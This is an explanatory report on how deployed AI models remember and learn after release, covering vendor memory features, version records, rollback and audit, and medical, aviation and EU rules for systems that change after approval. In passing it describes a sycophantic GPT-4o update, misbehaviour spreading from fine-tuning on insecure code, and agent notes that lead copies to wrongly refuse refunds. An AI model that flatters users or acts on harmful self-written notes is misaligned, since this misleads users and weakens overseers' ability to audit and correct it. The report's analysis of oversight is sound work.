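Apart from temporary differences during trials, every user of GPT-4o or Composer received the same new version. The two cases therefore provide evidence of drift in a shared model, but almost none about how separately trained copies diverge. The methods would also be hard to apply to one person's copy. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on 100,000 messages with hearts. Someone who received 50 messages a day and gave hearts at the average rate would give about 18 a year, so reaching 100,000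 would take more than 5,000 years. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could each provide enough data, and these copies would differ between customers.

These cases are also a selective sample. Tay and the GPT-4o update became known because they failed in public. Meta and Cursor published their own results, and Cursor was also promoting a product. An update whose slight harm went unnoticed would appear in neither group, and no company has published a full list of its live updates and their faults. The cases show that particular failures can happen and how companies found them, but not how often training on users goes wrong.

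## What companies let deployed models remember and learn

Several companies publish detailed help pages and developer manuals for their products' memory features, describing what a released model may keep, who can change it, and what happens when someone deletes it. These documents are evidence of a company's stated policy on one date, and the company can revise them at any time.

### Remembering a user and training on a user

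A company may save something from a conversation for the same user's later sessions, which changes that user's copy but not the model's weights. It may also add the conversation to the training data for a later model, which changes the weights that everyone receives.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory settings control personalisation, while "Improve the model for everyone" controls whether OpenAI may train on a personal account's chats and remembered information. If a user turns off only memory, ChatGPT stops personalising its answers with past chats, but OpenAI may still use those chats to train its next model. Turning off only the training setting keeps the personalisation but withdraws permission to train. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces.

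Anthropic also treats memory and training separately. Since August 2025 it has asked people on its consumer plans whether it may train future models on their chats, and their answer does not turn Claude's memory on or off.

Saved memories and training on chats differ in how quickly they take effect and how easily a user can undo them. A saved memory can change the next conversation, and the user can usually find and delete it. Training has no effect until the company releases a new model, and by then one person's chats have been mixed with many others, so nobody can pick out what they contributed.

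Meta and Google have also offered memory. Meta announced in January 2025 that its assistant would remember details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger, and that users could delete those details. Google announced in August 2025 that Gemini would draw on past chats by default. Either company may have changed its settings since.

### What ChatGPT draws on

Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can personalise its answers using past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. An older version of its memory keeps a list of saved items, while a newer one continually updates a broader summary. Some users can switch between the two.

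Users can read and correct the summary, but OpenAI warns that it is a high-level view and may omit details. A personalised answer may also come with a list of sources, such as an old chat or an email, but this list may not show everything that shaped the answer.

A user who told ChatGPT about a divorce and now wants it to forget may have to delete the information in several places. Deleting the chat may leave a saved memory behind, and deleting the saved memory leaves the chat, which ChatGPT may still use. The user has to remove both, along with any mention in the summary, uploaded files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring the subject up less often but does not delete the information from its source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

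Turning memory off does not delete a user's chats, and if the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from them. OpenAI may also make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, regardless of the memory setting. *Memory in ChatGPT* does not state whether memory is on by default for new personal accounts. In healthcare and regulated workspaces, the newer version of memory is off by default, and an administrator has to make it available.

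### One memory for Claude's chat and Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, such as building a budget or drafting a report. On August 25, 2026, Anthropic gave Cowork and ordinary chat a single memory, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who asks Cowork to write an update for a manager. The user has already mentioned in chat who the manager is and how she likes updates written, so Cowork has those details in memory.

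Cowork shares this memory only when it runs in the cloud, not on the user's own computer. Claude Code has a separate memory.

Since the update, Claude also adds topics to memory during a chat instead of summarising the conversation afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this removes the pause in which a user might have decided that a conversation was not worth keeping. A joke in chat about a manager who hates numbers could shape a document that Cowork writes an hour later.

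Memory is on by default in Anthropic's consumer plans. Users can read, edit or delete each topic, pause the feature, switch it off for a single chat before the first message, or permanently erase everything. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns on another setting. It never saves some details, including government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even on request. Deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it.

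The rules for organisations changed within three months of the merger, as a comparison with the August version of Anthropic's help page shows.

| Question | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does memory start on for members of an organisation? | No, an owner had to turn it on | Yes, in most organisations created since October 31. In older ones, each member has to turn it on |
| What happens to saved memories when an owner turns memory off? | Anthropic deleted them all immediately | They remain, and Claude can use them again if an owner turns memory back on |
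| Can chats outside a project use that project's memory? | No, each project had a separate memory | Yes, unless the user separates them |

An administrator relying on the August rules who switched memory off in November to erase everyone's data would not have erased any of it. Members cannot view or delete the entries themselves while memory is off for the organisation. The entries would be deleted only if the organisation had set a retention period that covered them.

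Owners cannot open a member's memories in the settings, but standard exports of conversation history include them. On Enterprise plans, a log records when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation but does not record a member's edits.

### Notes on a programmer's computer

Claude Code starts each session with two sets of notes. People write one set, in files named CLAUDE.md, to tell Claude how to test the code or format a file. Claude writes the other, which Anthropic calls auto memory. It covers four subjects: the user's role and preferences, the user's corrections and the approaches they approved, current work, and where to find outside information. Claude is supposed to leave out anything it could learn from the code.

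Auto memory is on by default in sessions on the user's own computer. Claude keeps an index for each project and reads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first, at the start of a conversation. It opens more detailed files when it needs them. All the files are plain text, which the user can edit or delete. They stay on one machine, so Claude Code may learn different things about the same project on a user's laptop and desktop.

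The LessWrong series recommended this arrangement as an example to follow. The notes are easy to read, but their history is harder to recover. Claude Code can stamp a file with the time Claude last wrote to it, but a person who edits the file by hand does not have to update the stamp. The program also deletes session transcripts after a set period while keeping the notes. A year later, a programmer may find a note such as "skip the slow tests before a release" and have no record of the conversation that led to it.

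Teams usually keep CLAUDE.md under version control, software that records who changed each line and when. Changes to the instructions people write are therefore often better documented than changes to the notes Claude writes for itself. Anthropic describes both as context that Claude tries to follow, but neither is binding. Anthropic advises programmers who want to block an action to use a hook, a small program that runs regardless of what Claude decides.

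### Memory stores with a version history

Developers who build agents on Anthropic's platform can attach a memory store, which the company introduced in April 2026 as part of its Managed Agents service. A store is a collection of text files that appears to the agent as an ordinary folder. A session can have up to eight stores, each with up to 10,000 memories, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*.

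The developer can give each store its own scope. For example, a company might attach one store of rules to every agent and a separate store to each customer's agent. It can make the shared store read-only, so that the file system rejects any attempt to write to it. That would block the most direct way for a harmful note to spread between copies. By default, though, an agent can both read and write.

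Every change to a memory creates a version that nobody can edit afterwards, except to redact it. Each version records the content, the time, the kind of change and who made it. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, when an agent makes the change, the record identifies the session but not the person who started it. Identifying that person may require other records.

To roll back a memory, the developer finds the version from before the trouble began and writes its content back as a new version. There is no single command for this, and it repairs only one memory at a time. If an agent has spread a mistaken lesson across 30 files, the developer has to find all 30. The version history helps by listing what each session changed. It survives if someone deletes a memory, but not if they delete the whole store.

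Anthropic keeps each version of a memory for 30 days. It keeps recent versions longer if the memory still exists, but doesn't specify how many. Developers who need a full history have to export it.

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes customers who report large benefits. The online retailer Rakuten credits memory with 97 percent fewer first-pass errors, 27 percent lower cost and 34 percent lower latency. Wisedocs, which checks documents, reports 30 percent faster verification. These figures far exceed the gains in the controlled experiments. They could still be accurate, because an agent that repeats one kind of task may keep making the same avoidable mistake until it has a note about it. But the announcement gives no sample sizes or explanation of how the customers counted errors, and a company chooses which customers to quote at a product launch.

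### Letting software tidy the notes

The notes that agents write while working accumulate duplicates, contradictions and outdated facts. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes an experimental feature for cleaning them up. In a "dream", Claude reads a memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds lessons it finds in the transcripts.

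The original store stays unchanged, so the developer can compare the new store with it and discard the new one. This is a safeguard against the damage that Zhang and colleagues found when models repeatedly rewrote their notes. A developer can also reduce the risk of such damage by starting each dream from the original records instead of the last dream's output, but the limit of 100 sessions may make this impossible for a busy agent.

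Preferring the latest value can also introduce errors. If a customer gives the right delivery address in May and a colleague types a wrong one in June, the wrong address will probably replace the right one. Someone would have to read the new store to notice the mistake, and a developer with thousands of stores is unlikely to read them all.

### OpenAI's always-on agents

OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, 2026, and described them in *Introducing dots* as always-on agents. On December 2, it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). A dot takes on continuing responsibilities for its user, such as a long project. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, as OpenAI explains in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

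OpenAI's Dots agents ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra model at launch, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). This suggests that two users' dots differ because of things outside the model, such as goals, permissions, files and connected accounts, rather than because OpenAI has trained a model for each person.

An agent with responsibilities that last for weeks has to keep some record of them. A dot could keep that record in files on its computer, emails it has sent, or tasks it has added to a calendar, even if these are not labeled as memory in any setting. This makes its memory hard to separate from its work, and a user who wanted to reset a dot to its original state would have to consider every place where it can write. Knowing that a dot has its own computer is not enough to determine what it remembers about its user, or whether clearing ChatGPT's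 memory would also clear what the dot has kept.

### Weights for one customer

Some companies also sell changes to a model's weights. Usually, the provider fine-tunes the model or trains an adapter on the customer's examples, and the result stays fixed until the customer pays for another round. Outsiders can change a leading commercial model this way, as Betley and colleagues did when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code.

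Some start-ups want to make such training continuous. Experiential Labs describes a service that uses a customer's existing traffic to models such as GPT or Claude to build a simulation of the customer's tasks, then trains a smaller model in that simulation. As the smaller model improves, it handles more of the requests, while hard ones can still go to the larger model. The customer owns the smaller model's weights and can run them anywhere.

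The company also promises to transfer what a customer's model has learned when a better base model comes out. That would answer Mowshowitz's objection that training knowledge into the weights leaves a customer a version behind. But Paula and colleagues found that the same training can affect two models differently, so a customer would need to test the new model before trusting it with the same work.

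Engram is more ambitious. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, propose in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. This is close to the product Knoche imagined, and both are based on the belief that notes are not enough.

All these offers are for organisations. *PersonalLLM* (2025), a research paper on tailoring models to individual tastes, argued against training a separate model for each person, on the grounds that it was impractical to gather enough data from each user or to store even a separate adapter for everyone.

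Storage now looks like a smaller obstacle than the limited feedback from each user. For a small model with 200 matrices of the size in the earlier examples, a rank-8 adapter covering all of them has 200 × 65,536, or about 13.1 million, numbers. At two bytes per number, it takes up 26 megabytes. Storing one adapter for each of 100 million users would take about 2.6 petabytes, which a large cloud company could handle. The same users' notes, at 25 kilobytes each, would need only 2.5 terabytes, about a thousandth as much.

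First Person Labs, a start-up that announced itself in November 2026, wants to personalise models further than ChatGPT's memory or Claude Code's notes do, according to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. A company could do that with a longer profile, a better search through past conversations, an adapter or a fully retrained model, so the launch is not evidence that anyone sells each user a separately trained model.

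### Pinning a version

Developers who want a model's weights to stay the same can request a specific version by its identifier. Anthropic's dreams can run on ten versions, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2, so customers can choose among older models.

Customers can pin a model version only until the company retires it. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That November, it also committed to preserving the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could then run a retired model again for an investigation, but the commitment does not give anyone else the right to do so.

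A developer can also attach a changing memory to a pinned model, so the version number alone does not identify what the developer tested. If the developer moves to a new model but keeps the old memory, the new model may read the notes differently from the model that wrote and used them safely. Neither the old tests nor tests of the new model without memory cover that combination.

### The products compared

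| Product | What changes, and for whom | Default | Controls | Record of changes | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | Saved details and a summary, for one account | Depends on plan and workspace | Correct, delete or switch off | Sources under some answers, and a version history for saved memories on some plans | Correct or delete entries |
| Claude chat and Cowork memory | A list of topics, for one account | On for consumer plans | Read, edit, delete, pause, reset or export | No log of members' edits | Only from an earlier export |
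| Claude Code auto memory | Text files, for one project on one computer | On in local sessions | Edit or delete the files, or switch off | Time of Claude's last write | Only from the user's own backups |
| Memory stores for managed agents | Text files, for whichever agents the developer attaches | Developer must attach a store, which agents can then write to | Edit, delete, export, redact or make read-only | A version for every change, kept for at least 30 days | Write an old version back |
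| Experiential Labs' custom models | The weights, for one customer | Customer must sign up | Customer owns the weights | Depends on what the customer keeps | Restore saved weights, if the customer has them |

None of the rows involves training the next general model on users' chats. This training has its own settings, and users cannot undo it.

### Reconstructing what a copy knew

To find out what information a copy had when it acted, an investigator needs the version of its weights, its standing instructions and settings, the notes the software retrieved, and the text of the session. Of the products in the table, memory stores for managed agents come closest to providing all of these.

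Suppose a shop uses such an agent to handle refunds. On March 3 it wrongly refuses one, and the customer complains to an ombudsman, who asks the shop on May 20 to explain. The model's identifier shows which weights the agent used. Anthropic keeps the session's transcript, which shows each file the agent read or wrote, until the shop deletes it. If the agent opened a note that read "refuse refunds on sale items", the ombudsman can see it in the transcript, and the version history may show which earlier session wrote the note.

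If the shop has deleted the transcript, the investigation depends on how often the note has changed. If it hasn't changed since February, it is still in the store. If agents have rewritten it every few days, the version from March 3 was guaranteed to be kept for only 30 days after an agent wrote it, and that guarantee expired at least 48 days before May 20. Even a surviving version would show only what was in the store, not that the agent had read it.

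If the ombudsman's experts had all the pieces, they could also give the same request to the same model many times, with and without the suspicious note, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did in their experiments. If the agent refused the refund in 80 of 100 runs with the note and 2 of 100 without it, the note would be the likely cause. The experts would have to run the test before Anthropic retired that version of the model, or with Anthropic's help.

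The consumer products would leave much less evidence of what a copy remembered when it made a mistake. An employee whose assistant had used a wrong figure could correct the memory afterwards, and the organisation's log would not record the change. An export of Claude's memory shows what it contained on the day of the export, so it helps only if somebody made one before the mistake. ChatGPT's newer memory keeps revising its summary, and the sources listed under an answer may be incomplete. The case for text memories depends on people being able to read them, and in these products people can usually read a copy's current memory but often can't read earlier versions.

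Better records would reduce users' privacy. A complete history of someone's assistant would be a detailed history of that person, and a user who deletes an entry about an illness reasonably expects it to disappear. An employer who could see every edit would also learn what each employee had wanted to hide. As a compromise, the redaction function in Anthropic's memory stores removes the content of an old version but keeps a record of which session or person changed it and on what day. An investigator could then see that evidence had existed, but not what it was.

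Most of these controls belong to the account holder or the developer. The customer who was refused a refund has no account with Anthropic and cannot open the memory store, so the ombudsman needs either the shop's cooperation or legal powers to demand the files. The help pages also leave out the figures most useful for judging the risk in advance. Anthropic says it evaluates memory for safety but gives no results there, and neither its page nor OpenAI's gives figures on how often the software saves something false or how its behaviour changes after a year of use.

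Outsiders can check some of what companies promise. A tester could tell an assistant an unusual fact, such as the name of an invented pet, confirm that it comes up in a new session, delete it by the documented steps, and ask about it every week for two months. If the assistant gave the fact again, the deletion would have failed. Otherwise, the tester would know only that the assistant had stopped using the fact in those answers. The company might still have it on a server or have already trained on it.

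## Rules for learning systems in medicine and aviation

Companies that sell AI assistants mostly decide for themselves what a released model may remember or learn. Makers of medical devices and aircraft usually need a regulator's approval before release, and that approval covers only the version the regulator examined. Both fields therefore had to consider approved software that later changes, and did so before the question came up for general-purpose assistants.

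### Locked and adaptive devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software as well as drugs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same during use. A maker that wants to change it significantly generally has to apply again.

In 2019 the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so it might give different results for the same scan at different times.

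The paper divides adaptation into learning and updating. An algorithm may learn from new cases, but a new version affects patients only when it goes into use. In one example, a skin-lesion app keeps learning from real-world data in a version that the maker has not yet distributed, while the version doctors rely on stays fixed. The maker tests the new version before releasing it.

These definitions do not fit language models exactly. Even a frozen assistant can answer the same question differently each time, and an assistant with locked weights but a growing memory behaves like an adaptive system.

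### The three parts of a change plan

The 2019 paper proposed letting makers describe future changes in their first application and have the FDA approve them in advance. Congress wrote this arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts a plan should contain, and the current edition, from August 2025, keeps them. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes planned in advance.

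1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. It states how often updates will come, whether software will install them without human involvement, and whether every device will get the same update or some hospitals will get their own.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. If a new version fails and the maker cannot resolve the problem, it must record the failure and not release the change. The protocol also covers how users will hear about updates, how the maker will monitor them and, where relevant, when it will roll them back.
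3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

The protocol compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original would reveal a slow decline that frequent updates like Composer's could hide. The impact assessment might have caught the combined effect of the changes that made OpenAI's GPT-4o update sycophantic, but only if OpenAI had measured sycophancy.

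The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan can break the law. The device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek to seize it or stop its sale. Changing the plan usually requires another application.

Another rule stops unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for other products. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed before those changes. The maker can use the changed version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

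### An X-ray reader and a change outside its plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices reads chest X-rays of hospital patients who have feeding tubes. When it detects a tube that is probably in the wrong place, it moves the image up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the maker to retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes, and to extend it to new X-ray machines if it performs equally well on them.

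The example leaves the accuracy figures blank, so suppose that the device catches 90 percent of misplaced tubes. For a new machine, the protocol requires the maker to show with 95 percent confidence that the device catches at least 85 percent. In a test on 50 images of misplaced tubes, it catches 45. That is 90 percent, but the lower limit of the estimate is about

0.90 − 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10/50) ≈ 0.83,

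so the maker cannot yet add the machine. If the device catches 180 of 200, the lower limit rises to about 0.865 and it passes. The plan would also need a limit on false alarms, because a device that flagged every X-ray would catch every misplaced tube.

In the FDA's example, the maker then uses the same images to teach the device to detect a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the maker still needs a new application because the plan did not mention that function. Other examples in the guidance also require makers to follow their plans closely.

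| Change | Does the plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The X-ray reader catches more misplaced tubes and works on new machines | Yes | The plan described both changes, and the device passed the agreed tests |
| The X-ray reader also detects collapsed lungs | No | The plan did not include this function |
| An intensive-care monitor turns out to predict a patient's decline before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this | No | The plan covered detecting a decline, not predicting one |
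| Ventilator software improves its advice for one group of patients at particular hospitals | Yes | The plan allowed changes for particular sites |
| The maker retrains the ventilator software as planned, but judges it against a different standard | No | The maker did not follow its protocol |

In the 2019 version of the X-ray example, the plan also let the software alert nurses directly once it had become accurate enough. The later example drops this change, and the guidance advises makers to keep planned changes within the uses the FDA has already authorised, with few exceptions.

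Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from CT scans. Its maker, IMVARIA, used a plan to update it to consider the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath) along with the scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new versions on the same 300 patients.

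The new version identified 44.6 percent of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 41.0 percent for the old one, a difference of three patients. It correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0 percent of the others, up from 86.6 percent. The protocol required the maker to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first measure ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed easily. The study is good evidence that the update did not make the device much worse, but only weak evidence that the device improved.

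Both versions were tested on the same patient cases that had supported the original authorisation. This makes the comparison fair, but if a maker tested many updates on one set of cases and kept the best, the scores would gradually become too high. Chan warned of the same problem with repeated safety tests. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will prevent it.

### How many devices have plans

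Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 percent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025 alone. Together that is 50 devices, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the studies cannot all have counted the same things correctly. The FDA's own records may be part of the problem, since the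 radiology study found that the agency's database and its device summaries disagreed for nine of 34 devices. By any of these counts, most new AI devices have no plan.

The public can see only part of the plans that do exist. Dabek and colleagues looked for the list of changes, the protocol, the assessment and a way to notify users, and found all four in 72 percent of cases. In the radiology study, the public summaries did not describe continuous monitoring or specify what change in performance would trigger retraining.

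The FDA is willing to consider plans under which software updates itself without a person releasing each update. It suggests that makers set clear boundaries for such updates and discuss them with the agency early. But Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were locked, and in October 2026 Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues wrote in *AEGIS* that this was still generally true. None of these studies names an authorised device that updates itself, though the public summaries are too incomplete to rule one out. So far, people in medicine have mainly used change plans to release new locked versions.

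### Monitoring a device while it learns

*Continual learning in medical devices* (Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim, 2021) proposed monitoring devices that keep learning and giving them standard tests as they learn. A standard test shows whether a device has become worse at cases it used to handle, while monitoring can show that its current patients no longer resemble those in the test.

Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's adverse event database, which found the reporting system inadequate for assessing the devices' safety. A gradual fall in accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so nobody has to report it. Afdideh and colleagues also point out that neither US nor EU rules specify which measures should trigger an update or rollback, or at what level.

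Their own system, AEGIS, shows how a maker might fill the gap. They demonstrated it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each time new data arrived, AEGIS retrained the model and tested it on the same 4,067 patients. It then approved the new version, approved it with conditions, sent it to clinicians for review or rejected it. A separate alarm warned if the version already in use was at risk.

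The original model caught 72.3 percent of sepsis cases. In one later round, the new version caught 70.2 percent. That was above the fixed minimum of 66 percent but more than 1.5 points below the original, so AEGIS sent the new version for review. In another round, the researchers added 25,000 deliberately corrupted records. The model then caught only 42.8 percent of cases, and AEGIS rejected it and raised an alarm.

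The model's overall score hardly changed in that last round. This score measures how well the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It stayed between 0.912 and 0.924 throughout, even when the model was missing more than half of all cases. A maker that watched only this score would have released a dangerous version.

AEGIS also checked for changes in the patients. It flagged every batch of at least 500 patients from a different hospital, and raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. But it compared only the patients' measurements, so it would miss a change in what those measurements meant, for example if a new treatment changed who recovered. This was a demonstration with illustrative limits, and no hospital used the model to treat patients.

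### Why aviation starts with frozen models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies aircraft in the EU, has deferred guidance on models that learn during operation. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval.

This caution stems partly from how regulators approve aircraft. On a large aeroplane, a failure that could cause a crash should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights cannot demonstrate this, because even 95 percent confidence would require about three billion hours without such a failure, or around 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence of how developers specified, built and checked a particular version of a component. If the component changed its own weights in flight, this evidence would no longer describe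 the version on board.

If each aircraft kept learning separately, two of the same model could respond differently to the same runway, and a pilot who had trained on one might misjudge the other. After an accident, investigators would have to reconstruct what the aircraft involved had learned.

A manufacturer can still improve a frozen model between versions by collecting data from flights, retraining the model on the ground and seeking approval for the result. The FDA similarly separates learning from updating, and AI companies might do the same by keeping learning systems in-house and releasing tested snapshots of them.

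### What could carry over to a general assistant

Much of a change plan would work outside medicine. An AI company could state before release what its copies may learn and from which data, who will share each update, and who must approve it. It could keep some tests secret from its developers, compare every version with the release checkpoint, and decide in advance what would trigger a rollback.

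For an office assistant, such a plan might allow notes about contacts and preferred formats but not about when to refuse a request. It might also require the assistant to refuse nearly as many harmful requests as it did at release. This is fairly easy to test, because people agree that an assistant should refuse a request for malware, for example.

Many of an assistant's answers can't be reliably checked. In the Fibresolve study, surgical tissue was available to support the diagnosis for 94.7 percent of patients, so the researchers could be fairly sure which answers were correct. There is no similar test for whether an assistant has given a start-up founder the right amount of encouragement. A company could ask reviewers to judge, but they might disagree, and the founder might prefer the answer they marked down.

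A change plan also depends on knowing what a change can affect. The X-ray reader can only flag an image or leave it alone, so retraining it on images from a new machine can only change which images it flags. Training a general-purpose model on one task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, as the experiments with insecure code showed. An AI company could therefore describe its training data precisely and still not know which behaviour to test.

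Personal copies are also hard to test because each one sees too few cases. The FDA allows plans in which different hospitals receive different updates, and a large hospital may see enough patients to test its own version. In the X-ray illustration, 50 misplaced tubes were too few to show that accuracy was no more than five points below the device's usual level. One person's assistant will rarely encounter even 50 cases of the same kind with known answers. A company could test its learning method on a sample of copies, but that would not test each copy before its update took effect, as a medical plan requires.

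A plan like the FDA's would work better for an agent with one well-defined job. If an agent only handles refunds, the shop's written policy settles most cases, and staff can build a test from several hundred past decisions marked right or wrong. The shop could then let the agent learn to read new kinds of receipt as long as it still passed the test, but require a new review before it began to negotiate prices.

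## General AI laws and company safety policies on changed models

Most AI assistants, unlike approved medical devices, have no regulator-approved version that their makers can compare later versions with. General AI laws and companies' safety policies therefore have to settle which changes to a released model require a new assessment and who decides whether the changed model is acceptable.

### Substantial modification in EU law

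The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment. This checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

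A "substantial modification" makes a new assessment necessary. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definition, in Article 3(23). A change made after release is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

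The definition covers changes to the whole system, so a change in memory could qualify even if the weights stay frozen. Other parts of the Act fit memory less well. For example, it defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", which would leave out notes in a text memory.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a tool that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE thinks these changes would probably count as a substantial modification, unless the initial assessment anticipated them.

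Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might regularly retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the score a candidate needs to reach the shortlist. The vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one. Each of these could change who gets an interview.

Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. In CERRE's example, the retailer would have to carry out the new assessment, though it would not need to retest anything the change did not affect. The original vendor must generally supply the information and technical access the retailer needs. But the Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the change, so the vendor may not know that its product now does something else.

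### Learning that the provider planned

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

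The exception resembles the change plans for medical devices, but often no regulator approves the plan. Providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, and outside assessors mainly handle biometric systems. The same company can therefore write the plan, judge it, and decide whether later learning stays within it. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad assessment leaves more room for learning, though national authorities can still challenge it afterwards.

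Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. For example, if a recruitment system favours one group of applicants, the employer will hire more of them, and the next round of training may treat those hires as examples of good candidates.

As an illustration, suppose that two equally qualified groups of the same size start with equal shares of the shortlist, and that each monthly retraining multiplies the odds in favour of one group by 1.1. In the first month that group's share rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, which a provider might dismiss as chance. After a year the odds are

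1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 to 1,

and the group has about 76 percent of the places. If the provider judged each month's change separately, it might never find a substantial modification.

CERRE suggests that authorities could periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial one. It would otherwise keep routine updates outside the rule, so that fear of a new assessment does not discourage companies from improving their systems. The report belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule, although the periodic check would add to their work.

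Changing one system can also affect another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it on data from more recent patients, under a plan made in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system then receives risk estimates that mean something slightly different from those in its tests, and it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification. A company with many AI copies that read one another's notes could face the same problem.

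### When the high-risk rules start

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A provider could therefore avoid the new duties for some time by not significantly changing an old system's design.

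The Act is less clear about an old system that keeps learning. Its preamble treats a "significant change" as equivalent to a substantial modification, and planned learning does not count as one. But that planning happens in the conformity assessment, which the provider of an old system may never have carried out. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, which CERRE described as forthcoming in June 2026.

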